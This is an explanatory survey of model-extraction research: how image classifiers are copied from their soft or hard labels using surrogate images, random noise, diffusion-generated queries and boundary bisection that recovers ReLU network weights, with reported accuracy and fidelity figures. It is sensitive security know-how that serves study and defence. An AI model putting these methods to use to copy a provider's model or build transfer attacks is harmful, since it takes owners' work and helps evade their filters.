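# Copying a classifier without its training data: synthetic queries and the decision boundary

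## How a model can be copied through its prediction interface

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model without seeing inside it, by sending it inputs and training a second model on its outputs. The original is called the target model (also victim or teacher), and the second model is called the copy (also substitute, clone or student). Researchers have extracted object detectors, recommender systems and language models this way, but the largest body of work concerns image classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counted 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers.

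### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural classifiers first compute a score for each class, the logit zᵢ, and then turn the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A simple classifier might take points (x₁, x₂) on a plane as inputs and give its three classes A, B and C the logits x₁, x₂ and 1. The point (3, 2) then has logits 3, 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. These probabilities are a soft label. A hard label is only the most likely class, here A. The hard label is A wherever x₁ exceeds both x₂ and 1. Similar rules hold for B and C, and together they divide the plane into three regions with straight edges that meet at (1, 1). The edges make up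 the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A point's boundary distance is its distance to the nearest edge, which for (3, 2) is the line x₁ = x₂, about 0.71 away. An image classifier divides its input space in the same way, but the edges curve and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions.

Soft labels give a copier much more information than hard labels. At (2.1, 2) the hard label is still A, but the soft label has shifted to 45%, 40% and 15%, which shows that B's region is close. With hard labels, the copier learns this only by querying points until the label changes. A single soft label also measures how far one class leads another, because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues,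 2019) ranks the possible grades of access: the label alone, the label with its score, the k highest scores, all scores, and the raw logits.

### From distillation to extraction

Training one model on another's outputs is a standard and legitimate technique. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and used it to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one that takes little compute to run. They train on soft labels, the probabilities the large model assigns to each class, because the probabilities of wrong answers are informative too. The large model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot, and such ratios show how the model generalises.

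Such ratios often involve numbers too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all logits by a temperature T before the softmax. At T = 5 the soft label of the point (3, 2) flattens from 67%, 24% and 9% to 40%, 33% and 27%. Both models use the same temperature during training. If pᵢ are the large model's softened probabilities for an input x and qᵢ the small model's, the basic loss is the cross-entropy

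L(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which reaches its minimum when the two lists match. Training minimises the average of this loss over the transfer set, meaning the inputs together with the large model's outputs for them. Where the true labels are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second cross-entropy term for those, at T = 1 and with a considerably lower weight. They also multiply the first term by T², since its gradients shrink as 1/T².

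On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors. When it was also trained to match a large network's soft labels, it made 74, compared with 67 for the large network. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the small network never trained on one. After they raised a single parameter, the network's bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They used the test set to choose the size of this increase, and the remaining inputs were still real digits, so the experiment is some way from learning without data. But it shows that soft labels on one kind of input can carry a good deal of information about another.

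*ADS-C* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, points out that the mechanism behind distillation also makes extraction possible. A company that distils its own model can read the parameters, reuse the training data and run the model as often as it likes, whereas an outside copier sees neither the parameters nor the training data. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) treats the hidden training set as the defining difference between distillation and extraction, and adds that every query raises the cost unless the copier has a device that runs the model. In 2016 Google's minimum price was 50 cents per thousand queries. Providers can also watch traffic for suspicious patterns, so a copier who sends many queries may be noticed.

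The copier cannot control the target's temperature, but a copier who receives the full soft label can get the same effect by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Jagielski and colleagues did this with T = 1.5. Hard labels cannot be softened this way, and the loss reduces to −log q for the class that the target returned.

### The loop, and the reasons for running it

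In the simplest form of extraction, the copier chooses inputs, sends them to the target once, stores each input with the target's answer in a transfer set, and trains the copy on these pairs. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) examined Knockoff Nets, an attack that works this way with ordinary photographs. Other methods repeat the process, using the current copy to guide the next queries, until they have used up the query budget, the number of inputs the copier may send.

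Papernot, Jha and colleagues ran such a loop with hard labels only in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). To copy a classifier of handwritten digits, the copier starts with perhaps ten images of each digit, queries the target for their labels and trains a first copy. For each stored image, the copier calculates how changing each pixel would affect the copy's output for the assigned class. The copier then shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount, according to the sign of that effect, and sends the new image to the target. The collection doubles with each round. The method favours directions in which the copy's output varies, because more examples are needed there to get the boundary right.

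Papernot and colleagues copied the target model to mount a transfer attack, in which the attacker alters an input until it fools the copy and then uses it against the target. In their attack on a network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, 84.24% of the altered inputs fooled the target. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance and distinguish it from theft. Reconnaissance also includes evading a spam or malware filter and inferring who or what was in the training data.

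People copy models to save or make money. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a user who extracts a model to avoid paying for each query. This can ruin a provider that charges little to train models and hopes to recover the cost from prediction fees. A thief can also open a rival service with lower fees, or avoid the expense of developing a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of avoiding development costs by copying its language model Claude, using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is evidence that the motive is strong, but it doesn't show how well classifiers can be copied, since a language model returns text and the campaigns didn't need to query it with noise.

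### Accuracy and fidelity

The two motives call for different measures of success. Someone who wants a working product cares about accuracy, the share of real test inputs on which the copy gives the correct label. Someone preparing an attack cares more about fidelity, the share on which the copy gives the same label as the target, right or wrong. For a target f, a copy g and N test inputs x with correct labels y:

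accuracy = (number of inputs with g(x) = y) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / N

Jagielski and colleagues organised the field around these two goals, accuracy and fidelity, and observed that they conflict as soon as the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target is right on 60 of 100 inputs. A copy that is right on all 100 agrees with the target on only 60, so it has 100% accuracy but 60% fidelity. To reach 100% fidelity, it would have to repeat the target's 40 mistakes, which would lower its accuracy to 60%. A copy with the same accuracy as the target could still agree with it on as few as 20 inputs.

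Real copies tend toward the first case. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked a classifier that was 91.76% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the copy, they took a larger network already trained on another image collection and trained it on 45,000 of the original images with the target's hard labels. The copy was more accurate than the target, at 96.29%, and had a fidelity of 91.95%. Their figures imply that it agreed with the target on 98% of the inputs that the target got right and only 19% of those that it got wrong. They conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies. This seems right as a rule of thumb but not as a strict limit, since this copy's fidelity is slightly higher than the target's accuracy.

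Fidelity also depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly extracted a classifier of clothing pictures, using the same training images but different random seeds. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to cause errors, and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs. Two models can therefore agree on most real pictures but much less often on other inputs.

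Measuring fidelity doesn't require correct labels, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes, so a copier can do it by querying the original model. But a copier without real data can test only on artificial inputs, and fidelity may be lower on real ones. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained a copy on artificial pictures from an image generator, its fidelity was 90.80% on held-out artificial pictures, the only figure such a copier could have measured, and 78.78% on real pictures.

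Copies with high average fidelity can also differ in their predictions for individual cases. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, and made thousands of slight variants of the copy by randomly switching off some of its units. Even among high-fidelity variants, they could find one that changed the prediction for up to 10% of people.

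Raw agreement is also misleading when one class dominates. If a fraud filter passes 95% of payments, a copy that passes everything has a fidelity of 95% and has learned nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two observers sorting the same material into categories, and his reasoning, which *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts, was that only the agreement in excess of chance should count:

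κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate pₑ, we multiply the shares of inputs that the two models assign to each class, then add the products. For the copy that passes everything, pₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ is 0. A copy that flags 5% of payments and agrees with the filter on 98% has a pₑ of 0.905 and a κ of 0.79. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

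With ten equally common classes, two models would agree by chance on only a tenth of inputs, so the CIFAR-10 copy with 91.95% fidelity has a κ of about 0.91. But two accurate models will agree on most inputs because both are right. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses a version of κ that allows for this by comparing only whether each model is right or wrong on each input. By that measure the same copy scores about 0.35, so much of its fidelity comes from both models being accurate and rather little from the copy reproducing the target's peculiarities. Extraction papers commonly report accuracy and raw fidelity without correcting for chance or for shared accuracy.

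### Choosing inputs without examples

A grid of points would be enough to map the regions in the three-class example on the plane, but a grid over images would require too many queries. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a number with 1,889 digits. Papernot and colleagues tried random Gaussian noise instead, but their copies failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise does not represent the inputs that the target normally receives.

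Truong and colleagues had more success copying a classifier of house-number digits. They sent it completely random inputs, and the copy reached over 84% accuracy on real digits, though they suspect that the task is just easy. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, even real images worked badly when they were of the wrong kind. With handwritten digits as queries, the copy never exceeded 37.2% accuracy. These results leave open what a copier should send without examples of what the target was trained to classify, since random noise may not be enough.

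## What it means to have no data and no prior knowledge

Papers on extraction call an attack "data-free" when the copier has no examples of the target's task, but they disagree on exactly what the copier must lack. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reserves the word for attacks that use no real data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rules out only in-distribution data, meaning inputs of the kind the target learned to classify, so the copier could still use photographs of other things. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper about protecting intrusion detectors in energy systems, describes data-free attacks as making queries from noise, without the original training data. Truong and colleagues have the strictest condition, that the copier knows nothing about how the training data is distributed.

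### Grades of prior knowledge

A copier might have any of the following, listed roughly from most to least:

- part of the target's training set
- surrogate data, meaning real data that the copier has collected and that resembles the training data to some degree
- real images that have nothing to do with the target's task
- a generator that somebody else trained on public images
- a few facts, such as the input size, the range of allowed values, the number of classes, or the type of network that suits the task
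- the query interface alone

In practice, everyone who copies a classifier uses some knowledge beyond its interface. A copier needs the input size to send a valid query, and usually the range of values too. Truong and colleagues build both into their method. They also choose a convolutional network for the copy because such networks suit object recognition, which means their copier has to know that the target recognises objects. Even their random noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, suits a target that expects normalised images. A soft label reveals the number of classes because it has one entry per class, but with hard labels the copier has to find the number by querying.

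Tuning is a less obvious source of knowledge. Truong and colleagues report that the copy's accuracy can be sensitive to their method's settings, but their query budgets don't include the queries needed to find good ones. A researcher can compare settings on real test images, which someone copying a classifier without data doesn't have.

A copy can also contain prior knowledge before the first query. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes that random queries can be enough to copy services built on the language model BERT. But BERT is public, so a copier can download it and start from there.

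Papers use the term "data-free" for several of these grades. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) uses real photographs from other collections. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses a pretrained image generator and defines data-free as having neither the training data nor in-distribution substitutes for it. Truong and colleagues start from random numbers and a few facts about the task. These situations are quite different, so results from one are weak evidence about another.

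*Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) shows roughly how far apart the two ends of the list are. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 79.30% accuracy. A copy trained on all the original images and the target's soft labels reached 77.81%, and a method that had only a small number of the original images reached 74.60%. A copy trained with noise as queries reached 14.79%, compared with 10% for guessing.

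### How close surrogate data has to be

Truong and colleagues tested the middle of the list by attacking one target with several sets of real images. They allowed at most 50,000 different images per attack, used soft labels, tried four temperatures and two training schedules, and reported the best result. Their CIFAR-10 target was 95.5% accurate. The copy reached 95.2% with the original training images as queries and 93.5% with CIFAR-100, which has photographs in a hundred classes from the same source as CIFAR-10. It reached at most 66.6% with SVHN's pictures of house numbers, and the 37.2% already mentioned with MNIST's handwritten digits. They had to enlarge the MNIST digits and repeat the grey values in all three colour channels before sending them to this target.

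They also blended the two kinds of image pixel by pixel. If xₜ is a CIFAR-10 image and xₛ a surrogate image, the query is

x = (1 − λ)xₜ + λxₛ

and the copy's accuracy fell as λ rose from 0 to 1.

The choice of queries mattered much less for a target that classifies house numbers. The target was 96.2% accurate, and copies reached 96.0% with CIFAR-10 photographs as queries and 89.5% with MNIST. When the copier had house numbers from only five of the ten classes, the copy still reached 96.1% on all ten. Similarly, Hinton and colleagues' network recognised 3s without having trained on any. Truong and colleagues conclude that the queries' similarity to the training data is critical for complex tasks but not for simple ones.

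The results of Nayak and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic about unrelated images. They noticed that a target tends to sort unfamiliar images into a few classes, which leaves the copy with almost no examples of the others. To balance the classes, they send each image to the target and keep it only if its predicted class isn't full yet. They stop when every class has the same number of images or the supply runs out. They also tried augmentation, which adds altered versions of each image to the training set.

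Their CIFAR-10 target was weaker, at 83.03% accuracy. A copy trained only on house numbers reached 40.46%, or 72.33% with augmentation. When they added photographs from Tiny ImageNet to balance the classes, the copy reached 79.19%. Tiny ImageNet includes cats, dogs and cars, so it overlaps with CIFAR-10, although they describe the collections as completely unrelated to it. Their computer-rendered images are a fairer test because they show simple geometric objects and landscapes in different weather. With balancing and augmentation, these images gave a copy with 75.76% accuracy, about nine tenths of the target's. So at least part of the gap that Truong and colleagues found may come from how they trained the copy and not from what was in the pictures.

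### What unshaped noise achieves

Noise works better than one might expect on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The table gives results for noise not adjusted to the target. Except in the row marked "hard", all the copiers received soft labels.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.03% | 95.93% | Roberts and colleagues |
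| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 94.79% | 81.18% | Roberts and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.16% | 75.31% | Roberts and colleagues |
| notMNIST (letters in many fonts) | 88.62% | 10.47% | Roberts and colleagues |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.2% | 84.1% | Truong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 95.5% | 10.0% | Truong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.03% | 14.38% | Nayak and colleagues |
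| CIFAR-10 | 79.30% | 14.79% | Wang |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 79.30% | 13.53% | Wang |

The first four rows come from Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, who came across the effect by chance. They generated 600,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in which every pixel was independently black or white, and varied the probability of a white pixel from 1% to 91%. The copier doesn't know what the target is for but does know its exact architecture, and the copy uses the same one without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Papernot and colleagues, whose copies failed to learn from Gaussian noise, had only hard labels.

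This works because real targets respond strongly and in varied ways to noise, and a soft label records the full response. If a target returned 10% for each of ten classes every time, the copier would learn nothing. Some classes are rarely the top prediction, though. In the MNIST experiment, 6 was the most likely digit for only 198 of the 600,000 images, and in the clothing experiment, sneaker was the most likely class for only 12. Roberts and colleagues gave the rare classes more weight in training, but the copy still labelled most shoes as sandals.

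Balancing and augmentation also help when the queries are noise. For Nayak and colleagues, balancing raised the copy's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 14.38% to 31.30%, and adding augmentation raised it to 67.40%. Noise can therefore copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, but on CIFAR-100 the same treatment only got the copy to 18.20%, against the target's 79.05%. Balancing can also be expensive for a copier who pays for queries, because discarded images cost as much as the ones kept. If one noise image in 50,000 is classified as a sneaker, as happened for Roberts and colleagues, collecting 6,000 sneakers takes about 300 million queries.

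The results also depend on details unrelated to the target's task. Roberts and colleagues trained a copy of an MNIST classifier on 60,000 images of uniformly random grey pixels, and it reached 11.72% accuracy. Nayak and colleagues used the same kind of noise and about as many images on the same task, and their copy reached 81.62% without balancing or augmentation. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, so a single failure with noise is weak evidence that noise cannot work.

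### Why some tasks can be copied from noise

Truong and colleagues suspect that reading digits is easy. Roberts and colleagues go further and propose measuring a dataset's complexity by dividing the copy's accuracy by the target's. MNIST scores 0.97, KMNIST 0.86, Fashion-MNIST 0.82 and notMNIST 0.12.

Whether a task is "easy" in this sense probably depends on the size and variety of the relevant patterns. Digits differ in a few strokes, whereas cats and dogs differ in combinations of shape and texture that change with pose. The target's accuracy alone can't explain the difference, because the house-number and CIFAR-10 targets of Truong and colleagues were about equally accurate, yet noise gave 84.1% for the house-number target and 10.0% for the CIFAR-10 target.

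The built-in assumptions of a convolutional network fit this explanation. The network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, a design that assumes neighbouring pixels are related and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The first layer in Roberts and colleagues' network works on squares of 3 by 3 pixels, and only 512 such squares are possible in black and white. One noise image contains 676 squares, and 600,000 images contain about 400 million, so the transfer set includes practically every input the first layer can receive from a black-and-white picture. Larger structures, such as the two loops of an 8, almost never appear by chance. The copy can therefore learn a lot from noise about how the target handles small patterns, but little about how the target combines them into large ones.

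Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues supports this. They replaced the independent pixels with samples from the Ising model, a physics model of magnets, in which neighbouring pixels tend to agree and form blotches of various sizes. On MNIST, 60,000 images with independent black and white pixels gave a copy with 76.58% accuracy, while Ising images gave 98.02%, more than 600,000 independent ones had achieved. They mixed weak and strong agreement between neighbours, so the copier didn't have to know the best setting. It did have to know that the inputs were pictures, since there is no reason to expect neighbouring entries in a table of census data to agree.

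notMNIST doesn't fit well. Letters consist of strokes, like digits, and the target sorted the noise more evenly than in the other three experiments, with at least 3,950 images for every letter. The copy nevertheless gave the same letter for the vast majority of real inputs. Perhaps the fonts vary too much, but Roberts and colleagues didn't test this.

### Queries from pretrained diffusion models

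Blotchy noise reflects a little prior knowledge about pictures, and a modern image generator reflects much more. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, was trained on a huge collection of captioned images from the web. Researchers have used diffusion models to copy classifiers since at least 2023. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in what else the copier knows.

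Thesia and Suthar give the copier neither class names nor example images. Their method, which they published together with a defence against it, searches among the inputs of Stable Diffusion, each of which is a list of 16,384 numbers. This is too many to search directly, so they choose a much shorter list θ and stretch it to full length with a fixed random matrix A:

z = Aθ

The generator turns z into an image and the target classifies it. A statistical model then uses the results so far to predict which θ to try next. The aim is to find images with a high entropy, which measures how undecided the target is:

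H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

In the three-class example on the plane, the point (3, 2) has an entropy of 0.83, and (2.1, 2), which is much closer to the boundary, has an entropy of 1.01. The method also generates slight variants of each z it selects and queries the target with them, so that the copy learns how the target's answers change near z.

After 2,000 queries, copies of a house-number classifier made with Thesia and Suthar's diffusion-based method agreed with the target on 52.1% of inputs, compared with 35.6% for the method of Truong and colleagues, which has to train its own generator from scratch. Thesia and Suthar call this disadvantage the cold start. It disappears with a larger budget. At 100,000 queries, the diffusion-based method reached 92.4% and the older one 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion-based method also led at 2,000 queries, by 41.5% to 25.1%, but trailed at 100,000, by 83.1%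 to 85.2%. On CIFAR-100, it led throughout.

These figures warrant caution because they are for hard labels. A hard label gives one class all the probability and the others none, so its entropy is always zero, and the search as Thesia and Suthar define it would have nothing to guide it. With soft labels, where the method makes sense, they report 65.4% for house numbers at 2,000 queries.

The figures for the older method are also a problem. Truong and colleagues themselves needed about 10 million queries with soft labels to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 85.2% agreement after 100,000 queries with hard labels is surprising. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, ran the same method with 5,000 queries and got 10.51% accuracy, which is roughly chance. Thesia and Suthar's targets started from weights pretrained on a large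 photograph collection, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not a hundredfold reduction in queries.

Shi and colleagues give their copier the class names. The copier prompts Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by the class name, generates 200,000 images and shrinks them to the target's input size. It labels each image with the class name from the prompt, so it can train a first version of the copy without querying the target. It then sends some of the images to the target and continues training the copy on the target's outputs.

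On CIFAR-10, where the target classifier was about 94% accurate, the copy was 80.6% accurate before the first query. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% after 5,000 queries with hard labels and 87.86% after 200,000. Most of the copy's accuracy therefore comes from Stable Diffusion and the class names. When Shi and colleagues left out the first stage of training, accuracy after 5,000 queries dropped from 81.8% to 47.9%.

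The target's answers helped more in other respects. With soft labels, 5,000 queries brought the copy to 88.8%. The answers mattered even more for the transfer attacks. After 150,000 queries, an attack that alters images in many small steps fooled the target on 70.79% of the altered images when the copier had received hard labels, and on 98.68% when it had received soft ones.

*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving the copier class names, because a name may happen to be a good prompt and someone who doesn't know the target's task wouldn't have it. The copier instead starts with one real image per class. A model that compares images with text finds a prompt to match the image, Stable Diffusion makes ten new images from the prompt, and the target labels them. The prompt's score is the share of images that the target puts in the intended class. The method mixes and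 refines the more successful attempts and uses the failures as counterexamples. In one case, the example image for "person" also showed a large dog, and the first prompt produced only dogs and scored 0. The next prompt, found using a dog as a counterexample, scored 1.

With 500 hard-label queries per class, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 49.6%, compared with 27.4% for prompts made from class names. Shi and colleagues got 81.5% from class names with the same total of 5,000 queries, but their copy also trained on 200,000 images that the target had not labelled, which the 27.4% experiment left out.

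### Whether a public image generator counts as prior knowledge

Calling these methods data-free is defensible. The copier collects no images of the target's task, never sees the training set, and uses Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. A provider assessing what an outsider could do should assume the outsider has it.

However, "no prior" is the wrong description of what the copier knows. A copier can know what the inputs look like and what the classes mean. Thesia and Suthar's copier knows only the first, so without queries its copy could do no better than guess. Shi and colleagues' copier knows both, and its copy's 80.6% accuracy before any query directly measures how much the two kinds of knowledge contribute together. The CIFAR-10 classes are ordinary things such as cats, ships and trucks, so the web contains a great many pictures of each. For this task, a generator trained on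 the web is therefore closer to surrogate data than to unrelated images, even though the copier has no actual photographs.

The generator is less useful for more specialised tasks. Zhuang and colleagues also copied a classifier that sorts satellite images by land use. Prompts made from class names gave 51.2%, because Stable Diffusion drew generic landscapes rather than satellite views. Their method gave 65.9%, and queries with the real training images gave 95.6%. They note that medical images are also difficult, because the diffusion model has limited knowledge of them. Surrogate data is also hardest to find for specialised tasks like these.

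## What points on a decision boundary reveal in exactly solvable cases

Copiers can also choose queries by how the target answers, regardless of what the inputs look like. The most informative inputs are then those on the decision boundary. A hard label normally shows only which logit is highest, not by how much. The logits of two classes are equal on the boundary between them, so each point there gives the copier an equation about the target, even though the target returns only class names. If the classifier is simple enough, the copier can solve these equations and recover the whole boundary.

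### Bisection and the linear classifier

To find a boundary point, the copier takes two inputs with different labels and queries the point halfway between them. The ends of at least one half of the segment still have different labels, so the copier keeps such a half and repeats. In the three-class example on the plane, (3, 2) belongs to class A and (2, 4) to class B. The first midpoint, (2.5, 3), belongs to B, and the next, (2.75, 2.5), belongs to A. The search converges to about (2.67, 2.67), where the logits of A and B are equal. Each query halves the remaining segment, so 20 queries shrink it to about a millionth of its original length.

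A linear classifier with two classes and d input values chooses the class by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in d dimensions, and every boundary point x satisfies

w·x + b = 0

The classifier has d + 1 unknown numbers, but multiplying them all by the same positive factor changes no label. The copier therefore needs only d boundary points, provided they are in general position, meaning that none of the d equations follows from the others. The labels of the starting inputs show which class is on which side.

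For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. At 20 bisection steps per point, copying the classifier takes 784 × 20 = 15,680 queries, plus a few more to find starting inputs. With soft labels, 785 queries would be enough, because each answer gives the value of w·x + b. Hiding a linear classifier's probabilities means that copying it takes about 20 times as many queries, but doesn't prevent it.

More steps improve the precision until rounding in the target's arithmetic hides any further difference. The input format can stop the search much earlier. If an interface accepts only whole brightness levels from 0 to 255, the copier can only narrow the boundary's position to the gap between two neighbouring images. Errors in the points also tilt the estimated boundary more when the points are close together. If two boundary points on the plane are each off by 0.001, the line through them is tilted by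 at most about 0.1 degrees when they are 1 apart and about 11 degrees when they are 0.01 apart.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) treats model extraction as a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The learner usually picks them from an existing collection, but in query synthesis it makes them up, as anyone copying a classifier without data must. A learner needs about a million randomly placed labelled points to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within a millionth, but only 20 if it can choose each point by bisection. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the desired precision, and for a linear classifier in d dimensions it is roughly d times that logarithm.

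Bisection is also close to the best possible method here. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, and 784 numbers with 20 binary digits each contain 15,680 bits, so no method can reach this precision for every linear classifier with far fewer hard labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested only linear two-class models, though they expected the approach to extend to neural networks.

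### How bends reveal the units of a ReLU network

The best-understood extension is to fully connected networks with ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. If the result is positive, the unit is active and passes it on. Otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches between these states, the logits are linear functions of the input and the decision boundary is flat, but the boundary bends where a unit switches.

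Suppose a network has two positive inputs and the units h₁ = max(x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − 1, 0), and returns class A if h₁ − h₂ is greater than 1. Where x₁ is below 1, h₂ is inactive and the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is above 1, the boundary is the diagonal x₂ = x₁. The boundary bends at (1, 1), which is on the line x₁ = 1, where h₂ switches between inactive and active. By finding the bend, a copier can locate a point on that line using only the network's labels.

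When the classifier has more than two inputs, a bend also narrows down the unit's weights. The normal of a flat piece is the direction at right angles to it, and switching a unit on adds a multiple of the unit's weights to the normal. In the example, the normal changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 1), and the difference, (−1, 0), is a multiple of h₂'s weights, (1, 0). From hard labels, the copier can learn the directions of the two normals but not their lengths, so it knows only that the weights lie in the plane through both normals. A second bend from the same unit gives another such plane. The two planes generally meet in a single line, which fixes the weights up to a scaling factor.

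Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues turned this into a procedure for whole networks in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). The copier bisects to a boundary point, takes a small random step, bisects again, and follows the direction between the two points until the labels show that the boundary has bent. To measure the normal on each side of the bend, the copier shifts a boundary point slightly along one axis, bisects to find how far it has to move along another to return to the boundary, and repeats this for every axis. The copier then sorts the bends by unit, using the fact that planes from different first-layer units generally don't share a line.

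The sign of the scaling factor is still unknown. The factor's size doesn't matter, since the next layer can compensate for it, but the wrong sign would swap the unit's active and inactive sides. To find the sign, the copier walks away from the bend in both directions until it reaches a bend caused by a unit in a later layer. The walk is usually shorter on the active side, because the unit's own output also changes there and tends to make later units switch sooner. A single comparison is unreliable, so the copier takes a majority vote over many bends. If 55% of comparisons favour the correct side, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence. Once a layer is known, the copier can compute its outputs and use them as the inputs to the next layer.

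### Network sizes and obstacles

Carlini and colleagues tested the procedure on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 units in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Previous hard-label attacks had handled networks with at most four hidden units. The target was 52% accurate, which is normal for fully connected networks on these photographs. The team recovered all the parameters, but they calculated normals from the target's own weights, assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers at each stage, and left out the time for sorting the bends, which they thought would take weeks. The experiment shows that the individual steps can work at this size, but not that an outsider could carry them out.

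Sorting may take much longer than weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the original method would need about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to sort 100,000 bends for the first layer of a network with the same layer sizes. Their method instead calculates an approximate weight vector from each bend. Bends from the same unit give nearly parallel vectors, which a computer can compare quickly. This reduced the time for the first layer to 6.4 hours, although they still used the target's internals to find the bends.

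They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, using only labels. These layers reuse the same few weights across the image, so bends from many positions help determine them.

Units that almost never switch between active and inactive are a deeper problem. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and clothing pictures and fed them random inputs. The smallest probability that a unit would be active, or inactive, fell exponentially with depth. Units that rarely switch produce few bends, so the number of queries needed to find one can also grow exponentially. Leaving out a unit that is always inactive does no harm, because it contributes nothing to the output, but leaving out one that is always active makes the reconstruction of every later layer inaccurate.

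To handle such a unit, they infer its influence from the bends that units in the next layer cause. The reconstruction may differ from the original network, but it gives the same answers as long as the unit stays active.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, completed the first extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. They replaced the walks for finding signs with a calculation on bends that the copier already has. The normal on the active side of a bend contains a multiple of the unit's weights, so across many bends the active-side normal varies more in its alignment with those weights than the inactive-side normal does. In a test with exact data on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the calculation used 50 bends per unit and found the correct sign for 506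 of 510 units. The walking method got 337 right from the same bends.

| Target | What the copier recovered | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers, 832 units | All parameters, with help from inside the target | No label-only count | Carlini and colleagues |
| Four hidden layers of 64 units | Weights, up to sign, of two layers and 26 units of the third | Up to 4.9 billion per layer | Chen and colleagues |
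| LeNet-5 | The convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | Chen and colleagues |
| Four hidden layers of 16 units | The whole network | 5.3 billion | Ito and colleagues |
| Six hidden layers of 16 units | All but one to three rarely active units | 106 billion | Ito and colleagues |

For the networks in the last two rows, the copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of Gaussian noise inputs. Ito and colleagues also used noise to decide which units were too rarely active to count. A unit that is rarely active on noise could be active on real digits, so the six-layer copies might agree with their targets less often on real images. The recovered weights were still very accurate, and much closer to the target's than training usually achieves, even with the target's own images.

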